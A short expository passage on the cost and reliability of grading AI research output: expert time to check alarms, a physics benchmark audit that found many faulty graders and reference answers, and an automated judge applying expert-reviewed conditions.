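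Experts need time to confirm even accurate alarms. At 4.7 alarms per paper, the 2,500 machine-learning papers would produce about 11,750 alarms. If an expert needed 20 minutes to check each one, the full set would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, which is presumably why the experts examined only 316.

Some expert audits correct the graders. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that specialists reviewed answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong. In most of the cases they audited, the grader or the reference solution was wrong, or the question was ambiguous. After they repaired or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of the rise may come from removing difficult questions along with faulty ones, but without the specialists' review, many correct answers would still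 count as errors.

If experts review the grading conditions and an automated judge applies them, the experts' workload depends on the number of research questions instead of the number of submissions. For *Into the Unknown*, contributing scientists reviewed each list of conditions once, making 112 edits in total, and the judge then applied each list to nine submissions. Grading all 135 submissions took about 63 hours of computing, compared with 1,943 hours to produce them. But someone still has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, because an error in the judge would affect every submission.
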